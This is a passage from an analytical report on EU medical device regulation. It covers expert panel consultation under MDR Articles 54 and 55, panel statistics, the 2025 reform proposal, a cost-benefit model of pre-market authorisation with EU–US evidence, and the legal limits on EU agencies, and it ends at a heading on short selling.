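- the balance of benefits and risks for that type of device has become significantly worse, because of valid health concerns about its components or materials or about what happens when it fails;
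- reports of serious incidents with that type of device have risen significantly.

In practice one criterion is enough. The second and third concern the whole type of device, so a new artificial hip joint can come under scrutiny because older ones of the same kind have harmed patients.

The experts have 21 days to tell the notified body whether they will give an opinion. If they decline, they must give reasons, and the notified body can proceed. If they accept, a specialist panel must deliver the opinion within 60 days of receiving the file. Both periods start on the same day, so if screening takes the full 21 days, the panel has 39 left. Unlike EMA's clock for a medicine, the panel's does not stop for questions, and the law does not provide for extending the 60 days, as EMA's *Highlights from the 2nd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) notes. The panel now routinely meets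 the notified body during the procedure, which notified bodies at that workshop described as a significant improvement.

The screening experts would probably select the polymer valve because it is novel. The panel might then ask what one year of results can show about an implant that has to last fifteen years. If the panel finds the evidence insufficient, the notified body must, where necessary, advise the company to limit the valve to certain patients, carry out specific studies once it is on sale or change the instructions for surgeons. The notified body can also shorten the certificate's validity or impose other restrictions.

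The notified body must give the expert panel's opinion "due consideration", but it may disagree. If it does, it must fully justify its decision, and the MDR requires the Commission to publish both the opinion and the justification. The Commission must also send Parliament and the member states an annual overview listing the cases where a notified body did not follow a panel's advice.

EMA sends its opinion on a medicine to the Commission for a decision, but the expert panel sends its opinion on the valve back to the notified body, the certifier that the company chose and pays. If the panel misses its deadline, the notified body may go ahead with certification without the opinion.

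### Who sits on the panels

Article 106 of the MDR governs the panels. The Commission appoints their members for their clinical, scientific or technical expertise, and separate panels cover fields such as orthopaedics, neurology and eye disease. Members may not take instructions from manufacturers or notified bodies, and they must publicly declare their interests. EMA organises the work but does not write the opinions.

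Companies can also consult a panel before they begin their clinical studies. The panel can then object to a one-year trial while there is still time to plan a longer one. EMA recorded 17 completed pieces of this advice in 2024 and nine in 2025, far fewer than for medicines. The service for devices began as a pilot, and in May 2025 notified bodies had seen few files from companies that had used it. For most devices, therefore, the panel first sees the clinical evidence after the company has finished collecting it. EASA avoids this problem with aircraft by agreeing on the tests before the formal demonstration begins.

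### Article 55: after the certificate

Article 54 applies before the notified body certifies the valve, and Article 55 applies afterwards. The notified body must send the national authorities its assessment report, the instructions for use, a public summary of the valve's safety and performance, and any panel opinion. If it disagreed with the panel, it must include its reasons. An authority with reasonable concerns can then evaluate the valve, examine whether the notified body did its job, and restrict the valve or take it off the market.

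This is the stronger power, because a national authority can overrule the certificate. But by then surgeons may already have implanted the valve in hundreds of people, and they cannot simply remove it.

The Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, can also ask the panels for advice on the safety and performance of any device. The panels completed three pieces of advice for the group in 2023, two in 2024 and none in 2025.

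Neither article would have exposed the fraud at PIP, because the company's paperwork concealed it. The ASR hip is a better test. A panel reviewing its file in 2003 would have noticed that the clinical trial was missing, but only if the screening experts had considered the hip novel enough to select. Once the hip was on sale and patients began to need second operations, Article 54 could have brought other new metal-on-metal hips before a panel. Only Article 55 and ordinary market surveillance powers could have dealt with the ASR itself.

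### How often the panels give an opinion

The panels have reviewed few devices, though the number of applications has grown every year. EMA's *Medical devices*, part of its review of 2025, lists the figures for 2022 to 2025, and the previous year's edition includes those for 2021.

| Year | Applications screened | Opinions finalised | Opinions as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 9 | 3 | 33% |
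| **2022** | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| **2023** | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| **2024** | 73 | 6 | 8% |
| **2025** | 118 | 14 | 12% |
| **Total** | 277 | 31 | 11% |

The yearly shares are rough because the panels can finish an opinion in the year after the application arrived. Even in their busiest year so far, the panels gave far fewer opinions than the roughly 50 reviews a year the Commission had envisaged.

EMA's text for 2025 reports 115 applications screened, of which 11 needed an opinion, whereas its table gives 118 and 14. The 115 is probably not a misprint, because the text also describes it as nearly 60% more than in 2024, which fits 115 better than 118. EMA does not explain the differences, but the turn of the year is a likely cause of the gap in opinions. Three opinions are dated between 3 and 12 January 2025, so the experts had probably selected those devices in 2024. Excluding them leaves 11, though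 the exact match may be partly luck, since some devices selected late in 2025 will have received their opinions in 2026.

Those dates come from EMA (2026), which lists the 18 opinions the agency had not yet published on 10 March 2026. Eight concerned the heart and circulation and three concerned orthopaedics. All but one of the devices were class III implants.

The experts had selected 17 of the 18 devices for their novelty and one, an orthopaedic implant, because of health concerns about its type. They had selected none because of rising incident reports. The published opinions may show a different pattern, but on this evidence the procedure mostly selects novel devices and rarely responds to problems with established types, such as the one that came to light with metal-on-metal hips.

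### What the panels find missing

The panels most often complain that the company has too little clinical evidence. Medtech Insight's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* reported that, in the tenth opinion, the panel recommended more clinical data and a review of the device's risks, as panels had for most earlier devices.

At a workshop in December 2025, panel experts said that companies making orthopaedic implants often followed patients for too short a time, collected too little data on how long the implants lasted, and submitted inconsistent data. These gaps frequently led the panel and the notified body to different conclusions about the same implant, according to EMA's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025). The experts wanted companies to use good registries of repeat operations, like the British one that tracked the ASR hip.

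A company with a new implant cannot have ten years of results. The experts accepted that X-ray measurements or early tests of movement can be used instead, if there is a scientific reason to trust the substitute. The workshop also discussed certifying such implants in stages, so that patients could get them earlier while the company collected more evidence under supervision. That would resemble conditional authorisation for medicines and share its main weakness. Withdrawing a certificate after bad results would also do little for patients who already had the implant.

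Notified bodies and expert panels disagree partly because they do different jobs. A notified body has to decide whether the evidence satisfies the regulation. The panels said at the workshop that they judge scientific validity and clinical sense, and do not interpret the law. They also declined to set general benchmarks for evidence, because each opinion depends on the device and how doctors would use it. This is reasonable for a clinician, but it means notified bodies have to guess what evidence the next panel will accept.

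How notified bodies use a panel's opinion is harder to establish. When an opinion raises a broad or ambiguous concern, they often struggle to tell what the company should change, and the procedure gives them no way to ask the panel for clarification. The panels receive no feedback on whether anyone acted on their recommendations.

Team-NB, the European association of device notified bodies, complains in *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026) that when a notified body departs from a panel's opinion, its justification is not published alongside the opinion. The opinion comes out only after the notified body has finished its assessment. By then the company may have supplied more data or narrowed the device's use, so a patient may be reading about problems that have already been fixed. Team-NB wants the opinion and the justification published on the same platform, which would help notified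 bodies defend their decisions and let everyone else judge them.

### Does an opinion make a difference?

The procedure causes little direct delay. If every file took as long as the law allows, the nine devices in ten that receive no opinion would wait three weeks and the rest would wait 60 days, an average of about 25 days. One criticism is that the procedure delays good devices without giving anybody the power to stop bad ones.

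An opinion can cause a much longer delay if the panel asks for evidence that the company does not have. Seven of the 18 unpublished opinions were more than a year old in March 2026, and the oldest dated from March 2024. EMA publishes an opinion once the notified body completes its assessment, so the assessments of those devices were apparently still unfinished. This suggests that notified bodies do not simply file the opinion and sign the certificate. But the list does not include reasons for the delays. One company may be running another study, another may have run out of money, and a notified body may be slow for reasons unrelated to the panel.

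There is better evidence that the procedure affects what notified bodies do before they submit a file. At the December 2025 workshop, they said that when they are uncertain, they tend to be more conservative and often ask manufacturers for stronger evidence, to reduce the risk that a panel will disagree. Notified bodies do not want to explain in public why they overruled a panel of independent experts. Some devices may therefore reach the panels with stronger evidence and pass screening without an opinion, so the 11% figure probably understates the procedure's influence. National authorities' comments on devices made with animal tissue seem to have had a similar effect.

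This influence depends on the notified body caring about its reputation and on the public being able to see what it did. A notified body willing to defend a weak decision can still certify the device, whereas EMA's committee does not have to persuade the drug company. The procedure is a real check on a small number of novel implants, but even without giving the panels a veto, it would be stronger if they and the public could find out what happened after each opinion.

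### The December 2025 proposal

The Commission proposed revising the MDR after an evaluation found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients, according to Amand-Eeckhout's (2026) summary for Parliament's research service. The proposal would narrow the consultation procedure but give the panels more work outside it.

Only class III implants would still go through the procedure. Infusion pumps and other class IIb devices would no longer need to. The panels would issue only slightly fewer opinions, judging by the list of unpublished opinions, where one device in 18 was class IIb.

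The exemption for devices covered by common specifications would also extend to those covered by a harmonised standard. If a standard addressed the principles of clinical evaluation for a type of heart valve, and the notified body confirmed that the company had followed it, no panel would review the file. Team-NB objects that standards and common specifications arrived too slowly in the MDR's first years, and says the Commission should fix this before basing new exemptions on them. It adds that a standard with some clinical clauses may not cover every clinical question, and usually describes a typical device rather than the specific claims a company makes for its own.

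The most novel implants would probably still reach the panels, because a device with no close predecessor is unlikely to have a standard. The risk lies with a product that resembles its predecessors but comes with a new claim, such as a familiar type of valve that the company wants to offer to much younger patients. Industry engineers do most of the drafting of standards, so manufacturers would also gain some influence over which of their products escape public review.

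The proposal would change Article 55 to allow devices already on sale to be re-examined. If the Medical Device Coordination Group or the Commission had reasonable concerns about a device, expert panels or specialised laboratories could examine it, and the notified body would have to give their advice "utmost consideration". Team-NB notes that no such laboratories for medical devices exist yet, and that the proposal sets no deadline for the advice. It fears that a manufacturer could resist action by its notified body by arguing that the experts had not finished. A deadline would solve much of that problem.

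The panels would also advise on whether a borderline product counts as a medical device and on disputes between countries over a device's risk class. They would help decide which products qualify as "breakthrough" devices or as "orphan" devices for rare conditions, both of which could follow adapted routes to certification. EMA completed five requests for orphan status in a pilot in 2025. The European Commission also wants EMA to help national authorities coordinate their work on classification, clinical studies, incident reports and market surveillance.

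### The notified bodies' objections and Parliament's vote

Notified bodies want more contact with the panels. Team-NB proposes an optional exchange before a panel adopts a negative opinion, and meetings between the company, the notified body and the panel before the company submits its file. It also wants a central office to handle deadlines and paperwork, an idea inspired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

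Its most debatable suggestion is that notified body employees should be able to sit on the panels as individual experts. Current rules bar panel members from having interests in a notified body. Team-NB would instead bar experts only from cases that involve their own employer. The panels would gain members who know how certification works in practice, but these members would review the work of their employer's competitors, whose employees might later review their employer's work. The value of the procedure lies in the experts' independence from the certification business.

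Team-NB most strongly criticises changes outside Articles 54 and 55. The proposal would drop the requirement for unannounced audits of specific products, which the EU had strengthened after the PIP fraud. It would also let "well-established" technologies, including some high-risk ones, reach the market without a notified body examining their technical documentation. Team-NB supports lighter rules for simple implants such as screws, but considers the definition of "well-established" far too loose. Notified bodies already use a similar definition from official guidance, and one company argued that its smartphone app for ultrasound images was well established because it had been sold in the United States for 18 months.

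Team-NB believes the combined changes would leave some high-risk devices with less oversight than they had before the MDR. Notified bodies have a financial reason to oppose cuts to audits and file reviews, because they charge for both. But the PIP case supports their argument for surprise visits, and the panels could not make up for fewer visits, because they see only the clinical file.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. Pharma Deutschland, a German pharmaceutical industry association, welcomed the result in its statement *MDR-Reform* and praised changes to risk classes, fees and safety requirements. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies including PIP's certifier TÜV Rheinland, said the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and warned of fewer independent checks.

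After the committee's vote, Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text before the law changes. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that their negotiations could start around the end of the year. Until a new law applies, notified bodies must keep consulting the panels on class III implants and the class IIb devices that the Commission wants to exempt.

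## When prior permission is worth its cost: a model and the evidence

Authorisation stops some harmful products that self-declaration would let through, but it also holds back some good ones. A short formula puts both effects in the same units and shows which facts about a product matter most.

### The formula

Suppose a company has a new product, and nobody yet knows whether it is good or harmful. Requiring an authority's permission is better than self-declaration when:

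**p(1 − β)Hs > c + (1 − p)B[d + α(T − d)]**

The left side is the harm the authority can expect to prevent. The right side is the cost of the review plus the benefits people lose when the authority delays or refuses good products. The values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | Chance that the product is harmful | 5% |
| **β** | Share of harmful products that the authority wrongly approves | 30% |
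| **H** | Harm per year from a harmful product | €100 million |
| **s** | Years on sale until somebody notices the harm | 5 |
| **c** | Cost of the review | €5 million |
| **B** | Yearly benefit of a good product | €10 million |
| **d** | Delay in years | 1 |
| **α** | Share of good products that the authority wrongly refuses | 5% |
| **T** | Product's life in years | 10 |

With these values, the left side is 0.05 × 0.70 × €100 million × 5, or €17.5 million. The right side is €5 million plus 0.95 × €10 million × (1 + 0.05 × 9), or €18.8 million, so self-declaration is slightly better. If the harm takes ten years to notice instead of five, the left side doubles to €35 million and permission is clearly better.

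Most of the cost in this example comes from keeping good products off the market. The year's wait costs €9.5 million and wrong refusals cost €4.3 million, compared with €5 million for the review itself. Whether to require permission therefore depends partly on how well the authority would do its job, and modest improvements would change the answer here. Permission would pay for itself if the review took ten months instead of twelve, or if the authority wrongly approved 24% of harmful products instead of 30%.

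Real products are more complicated than the formula. In the formula, a product is either good or harmful, although a cancer drug can save some patients and kill others. Harm also continues at a steady rate and stops as soon as somebody notices it, but in practice a company may dispute the evidence for years, and an implant stays in the body after a recall. A euro of harm counts the same as a euro of lost benefit, even if the harm falls on people who never chose to use the product. For a new technology, any estimate of p may be little better than a guess.

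The formula also leaves out two benefits of permission. Companies may abandon bad products because they expect an authority to examine them, which would lower p. The evidence an authority demands can also help buyers choose among the products it approves. But the formula can understate the cost of permission too, because c covers the authority's work and not the company's trials, which can cost much more. If a company runs a trial only to get permission, its cost should be added to c and the extra time to d.

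### Damages as an alternative to permission

Companies that declare their own products safe may still have to pay damages if they are wrong. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell asked when this threat is enough to control a risk and when safety regulation works better. His answer depends on whether companies or the authority know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

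Liability for damages works well for a pillar drill. The manufacturer knows the machine better than any official, an injured worker knows which machine caused the injury, and the company can probably afford the compensation. Courts are involved only when somebody gets hurt, whereas an authority that examined every drill would spend most of its time on safe ones.

The threat of damages is much weaker if a company could do €500 million of harm but has only €50 million. Its financial reason to take care is limited to the €50 million it can lose, and its victims may go unpaid, as happened when PIP became insolvent. Victims may also fail to sue because the harm appears years later or has several possible causes. Slow or hidden harm therefore strengthens the case for permission by raising s and by weakening the threat of damages, which can raise p.

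Shavell concluded that societies' choices between liability and regulation had been, broadly viewed, rational, and he stressed that using both is often best. But his "regulation" means any safety rule that applies before an accident, which would include a requirement that a drill have a guard, even if the manufacturer checks the guard itself. His argument therefore explains why some products need public safety rules, but requiring an authority's permission needs a further justification, such as harm that officials checking products on the market would discover too late.

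### How applicants shape an authority's mistakes

A regulator's mistakes depend partly on which products companies submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models approval as a game between a company and a regulator. The company starts out knowing more than the regulator about its product's quality. It can pay for an experiment whose result both sides see, submit the product, or give up. The regulator approves or refuses a submitted product. It has a higher standard than the company, which would willingly sell a marginal product.

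The regulator learns from the company's behaviour as well as from the experiments. A large company can easily afford more tests, so if it submits early, it is probably confident, while a small company may be avoiding the cost of another test. The regulator therefore trusts early submissions from large companies more and wrongly approves more of them. After long development, the pattern reverses, because a small company that kept paying for tests probably believed in its product, whereas a large one may have continued because the early results were disappointing.

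Carpenter and Ting tested this on FDA-approved drugs. They measured wrong approvals partly by how much text a government audit devoted to serious label changes after approval. Their data covered 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, and half had such changes. The results mostly fitted the theory, but the effect for large companies with short development times was significant only in a group of 18 drugs, and disappeared when they widened the group to 34. A label change may also mean that doctors were watching a drug closely, not that the FDA should have refused it.

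They did not try to count wrong refusals. The United States eventually approves most drugs that other countries have approved, and nobody can observe how a drug that every country refused would have performed. The α in the formula is therefore almost impossible to measure, and β is only somewhat easier.

Their database also shows that a lot of selection happens before an authority decides. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing and had reliable records, companies had submitted only 2,789 to the FDA, or about one in six. They had abandoned many of the others, and the status of some was unresolved. An analyst who estimated p from the applications alone would miss the bad products that the need for permission had already discouraged.

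### Do the sectors fit the formula?

Medicines fit the model well. Most drug candidates fail in human trials, so p would be high without those trials, and harm can be hard to see, as it was with thalidomide. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, but these were already common among the older patients who took it, so doctors could not tell which ones the drug had caused. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved Vioxx, so it is an example of wrong approval as well as slow discovery of harm.

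Aircraft do not fit the formula as written. People notice a crash within hours, so s looks very short, but a single crash can kill hundreds of people. For such products, the formula should use the total harm done before somebody can stop it instead of Hs. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that total includes a second crash less than five months after the first. EASA also starts its work during development, so certification adds less delay than a review of a finished product would.

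Severe injuries alone do not justify requiring an agency's permission, as dangerous machinery shows. Suppose one machine design in ten is harmful, and each harmful design would do €5 million of harm in the year before accidents revealed the fault. An agency that caught 70% of harmful designs would prevent an average of €0.35 million of harm per design. Suppose also that a good machine is worth €2 million a year for ten years, and that the review costs €0.1 million, takes three months and wrongly refuses 2% of good machines. Permission then costs an average of about €0.9 million per design. These numbers are also invented, but they show that permission can cost more than the harm it prevents when faults are discovered quickly, even if the chance of harm is high.

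In this example, permission would be worth its cost if the accidents continued for three years. The result therefore depends on when the harm stops, not just on when somebody notices it. This helps explain why repeated serious accidents are one of the grounds for requiring a notified body under EU machinery law. Another ground is a lack of standards, which raises p by making a harmful design more likely.

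The formula does not explain why air traffic equipment moved to EASA certification, because past harm was not the reason. But c can be negative if one central review replaces several others and lowers total costs, as EASA expected in this case.

Implants have a high s because an artificial hip may take years to fail. On this reasoning, they need permission before sale. But a notified body already has to give that permission, so comparing an agency with self-declaration cannot show whether an agency should replace the notified body.

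### Device safety in Europe and the United States

High-risk medical devices allow a rough comparison of the EU and US systems. The EU's old directives required evidence that devices were safe and performed as intended, whereas the FDA required evidence that they were safe and effective, which usually meant larger trials.

Hwang, Sokolov, Franklin and colleagues compared EU and US results in the *BMJ* in 2016. They studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched databases up to January 2016, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Regulatory Approvals of Medical Devices in the EU vs the US*. Of the 309 devices, 206 were approved in both the EU and the US, and 63% of those reached Europe first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*.

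Sixty-two of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a device approved first in Europe was 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall at any given time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the evidence for a difference is fairly strong, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

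The study does not show that notified bodies caused the difference. Companies chose where to launch, and may have taken devices with weaker evidence to Europe first. The Europe-first group also includes 103 devices that had no US approval. The FDA's requirements may have kept out poor devices among them, which would be an effect of regulation, but some companies may have stayed away because they were not interested in the American market.

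Alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that safety notices from manufacturers in the United Kingdom rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years. The review also reports that when researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including the clinical evidence behind the approval, only four manufacturers provided them.

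Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, describe two earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions. A Boston Consulting Group study, funded by the American device industry, found no difference in recalls between devices sold in both Europe and the United States. But the study left out devices sold only in Europe, where a weaker system would do most of its harm. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices that had been sold in Europe without FDA approval. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the FDA judged that the other eight would not have met its standard for effectiveness. Because the FDA chose the examples, they show that such failures occurred but not how common they were.

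European patients also got new devices earlier. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 devices and found that approval came three to seven years sooner in Europe than in the United States. Only seven of the 27 also had US approval. The researchers could not see the clinical data that notified bodies had used, so they relied on Austrian assessments from around the same time, which had been written to help decide whether to pay for the devices.

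Earlier approval is worth less if doctors wait for better evidence before using a device. A co-author of the *BMJ* paper argued that European doctors were doing this, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Stents are one case where this claim can be checked.

### What larger trials achieved for coronary stents

Coronary stents are small mesh tubes that doctors insert to keep narrowed heart arteries open. Grennan and Town studied their use from 2004 to 2013 with monthly data from 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 in the United States. Manufacturers had published a trial before launch for about 86% of the stents sold in the United States, but for only 20% of those entering Europe.

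| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Stents on the market in an average month** | 39 | 11 |
| **Typical number of trial patients before launch** | 280 | 1,313 |
| **Typical total trial time before launch** | 19 months | 28 months |

The trial figures come only from stents with published trials, so they may overstate how well the less-studied European products perform. Stents that eventually reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average, or 17 months earlier for stents that release a drug.

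Grennan and Town compared stents already on sale in Europe that were undergoing larger trials for the American market with those that were not. Both groups started with similar uncertainty about their quality. As the American results came in, European doctors' use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier. Use of the other stents showed no such pattern, so doctors seem to have learned from the trials rather than from everyday use. In an average month, though, 49% of the stents that European hospitals used were not yet available in the United States, so doctors were not simply waiting for the FDA.

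The researchers then built an economic model of the choices that doctors and companies make. They estimated that requiring at least 16 to 17 more months of trials in Europe would maximise total benefit, raising it by 3–7%. They could not statistically distinguish American policy from the best policy in the model. Europe also benefited from the FDA's extra testing requirements. If the United States had dropped them, total benefit in Europe would have fallen by an estimated 6.4%.

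Trials kept weak stents off the market, but much of this gain came from helping doctors choose among the stents available, which the formula leaves out. Good information gathered after sale could provide part of the same benefit. Grennan and Town estimated a gain of 15–18% in an extreme case where doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost. At the time, Europe did not systematically record which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

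The results depend on assumptions about how companies would respond to longer trials, and the model leaves out inventions lost at an earlier stage. Stents are also a favourable case for testing, because patients already had good alternatives while they waited. A patient with no other treatment could lose much more from a delay. Europe already required some safety testing, so the study measures the value of additional evidence about how well stents work.

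### The cost of slow drug approval

Critics of the FDA have long cited beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients later than European ones. In 1979 the researcher William Wardell told a congressional committee that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting consider the claim plausible, but note that it had no rigorous statistical basis and that they knew of no study confirming or refuting it.

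The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), passed in the United States in 1992, made a better estimate possible. It introduced fees for drug applications, and the FDA agreed to use the money to hire 600 more examiners. The agency also agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. Review times fell, but companies spent no less time on clinical trials. The law therefore shortened d without an obvious cut in the evidence behind each application.

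The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated the effect in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They valued the gain to companies and patients from earlier access as equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the possible harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even on an extreme assumption, the loss was about 56,000 years of life.

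The estimate depends on how much PDUFA sped up reviews, since review times might have fallen anyway. The life-years also come from putting a money value on access to drugs, not from counting patients who survived. The harm estimate leaves out drugs that turned out to be riskier than expected but stayed on sale. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed their data.

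These results show that delay can be expensive, but PDUFA kept the permission requirement and funded more reviewers. The fees were small compared with the value of the time saved. In 2004 the fee for an application with clinical data was $573,500, while the FDA had estimated in 1992 that each extra month of sales might earn a company $10 million on average. In the formula, such a change raises c a little and lowers d a lot.

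### What the MDR cost and achieved

In most comparisons between Europe and the United States, both the evidence required and the decision-maker differ. The MDR allows a different test because it demanded more evidence but left the decision with notified bodies. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) covers the MDR from its adoption in April 2017 to the end of 2024, as well as the separate regulation on laboratory tests.

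Giving the decision to a private certifier does not guarantee speed. A new certificate for a manufacturer's quality system and product now takes 13 to 24 months in most cases, compared with the 10 to 15 weeks that the Commission reported for a class III device in 2012. A medicine took about 14 months at EMA in 2025. These figures cover different products and tasks, but they suggest that notified bodies used to be quick partly because the law required less of them.

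Stricter evidence requirements were only one cause of the delays. The average notified body took 1,041 days to qualify under the MDR, which partly explains the early shortage of certifiers. Manufacturers and notified bodies each account for about half of the certification time. In a survey, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical or performance reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. The pandemic also disrupted audits, trials and supply chains.

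It is much harder to count the devices that patients have lost access to. In a 2024 survey by the industry association MedTech Europe, only 52% of manufacturers intended to move their devices for rare conditions to the MDR, and 29% planned to move none. Manufacturers said they were dropping products with low sales or profits, which fits the formula, because a fixed cost is easier to recover on a device that thousands of patients need than on one that a few dozen need. But these were plans, and the association represents companies that want lighter rules.

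Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities if an interruption in supply could seriously harm patients or public health. The European Commission had received 40 such warnings when it completed the evaluation, about a third of them for devices with no alternative. That is few for a market with hundreds of thousands of products, but the duty was new and does not cover devices that companies stopped selling earlier or chose not to launch in Europe.

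The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) lists reduced availability among the consequences of the system's problems. The full evaluation, however, concludes that the effect of the regulations alone on availability cannot yet be estimated credibly, because nobody has a reliable count of the devices on sale before or after the change. This more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, though the reported losses of devices for rare conditions are still a serious warning.

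By October 2024 manufacturers had filed 28,069 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates. The European Commission calls the number of certificates comparable with the number under the old directives, but it puts the older figure at 25,034, more than twice as many. Even an accurate comparison would not show how many devices had disappeared, because one certificate can cover several products.

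The benefits are just as hard to measure. Authorities now test over eight times as many product samples, and reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, which may reflect better detection or more harm. No major safety scandal has emerged under the MDR, but many devices on the market still have certificates from the old system, and problems with implants can take years to appear. The number of applications to run clinical investigations has stayed steady, even though the MDR requires such studies for more devices. Companies may be testing a larger share of a smaller number of new devices, or the stricter rule may have changed less than lawmakers expected.

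The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* puts the expected savings from the Commission's plan to simplify the rules at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. That total is about 2% of a €170 billion market. The estimate covers what companies and authorities could save, not the MDR's total cost, and excludes any harm that lighter checks might allow. The Commission estimated the savings without a full impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate given the urgency.

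### Would an agency do better with the same evidence?

Grennan and Town's results support requiring larger trials, but a law could require those trials whoever makes the final decision. A public authority can also rely on weak evidence, as the FDA did when it cleared a metal-on-metal hip without a clinical trial. None of the studies described here ran a fair test of an agency, which would give it and the notified bodies similar devices with the same evidence and then follow the patients.

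However, the choice of decision-maker can affect the evidence. The FDA helps decide how large a device trial should be, how long it should last and what it should measure. Notified bodies can discuss requirements with a manufacturer but may not act as its consultant, so they have less influence over a study before it begins. An agency might therefore obtain better evidence than a notified body, even if the law were worded the same way.

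Comparing an agency only with self-declaration can give the wrong answer for devices, because a notified body may do better than either. In the example from the start of the section, with harm that takes ten years to notice, the agency prevents €35 million of harm at a cost of €18.8 million, a net gain of €16.2 million over self-declaration. Suppose a notified body charges €3 million, takes nine months, wrongly refuses 3% of good devices and wrongly certifies 40% of harmful ones. It prevents less harm, €30 million, but costs only €12.8 million, so its net gain is €17.2 million, slightly more than the agency's.

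If the notified body wrongly certified 43% of the harmful devices instead of 40%, the agency would be the better choice. No study has come close to measuring either share precisely enough to detect a difference of three percentage points.

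## What EU law allows an agency to decide

The EU could not simply create its own FDA, even if an agency would make better decisions than a notified body. The FDA writes binding rules for medicines and devices and decides whether individual products may be sold. EU lawmakers normally leave binding detailed rules to the Commission. The treaties contain no article on giving powers to agencies, although several articles assume that agencies have some, so the Court of Justice has had to set the limits.

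### A scrap-metal levy and the Meroni doctrine

In the 1950s, imported scrap iron cost more than European scrap, and the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, made steel companies share the extra cost. Its executive, the High Authority, had bodies in Brussels set up under private law run the scheme and fix each company's contribution. When the Italian steel company Meroni did not pay, the High Authority ordered it to.

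Meroni asked the Court to annul the orders, partly because nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies had calculated the sum. Meroni also accused large Italian steel companies of dominating those bodies, according to the case file Patrin (2021) examined in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*. The High Authority first replied that it adopted the bodies' figures and could add nothing to them. Since companies also could not challenge the bodies directly, nobody would have had to defend the levy in court.

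The Court annulled the orders in June 1958. The missing explanation was sufficient grounds, but the Court also set a general limit on delegation, now called the Meroni doctrine. An institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the outside body ends up making policy. The Court reasoned that the treaty's division of powers among the institutions protects companies, and that delegating such wide discretion would remove that protection. The High Authority could refuse to approve the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this veto was enough.

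On this reasoning, an agency may decide whether a wing can carry the load the rules specify, but not how much more passengers should pay for safer aircraft. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that an administrative body could not adopt acts with the force of law.

### Smoke flavourings: may the EU create an authorisation procedure?

The Meroni doctrine limits who may hold a power. Lawmakers also need a treaty article that lets the EU create that power. For products, they usually rely on what is now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows them to harmonise national laws for the internal market by majority vote.

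The United Kingdom tested the scope of this article by challenging a 2003 regulation on smoke flavourings, which food makers produce by condensing wood smoke. The regulation banned every smoke flavouring made from a smoke product that was not on an EU list. A company had to apply to get a product listed. The European Food Safety Authority then had six months to give an opinion, after which the Commission had three months to draft a decision. An authorisation lasted ten years.

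The British government argued that the regulation on flavourings harmonised nothing, because a producer could read all of it without learning which flavourings were legal. It wanted lawmakers to use a different treaty article, which required every government to agree. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the challenge in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2005). It held that lawmakers may set up an authorisation procedure under the internal-market article if they put the essential elements in the law itself and precisely define the powers of the body that takes the final decision.

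The essential elements included a broad requirement that a flavouring must not present risks to human health. The United Kingdom called this too vague, but the Court accepted it in combination with a ban on misleading consumers, detailed rules on the wood and the burning process, and a list of the data that applicants had to supply. A law can therefore leave scientific judgement to the people who assess each product, as long as it specifies what they must look for. But the Commission took the final decision here, so the Court did not settle whether an agency could do so.

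### Short selling: binding decisions by an agency

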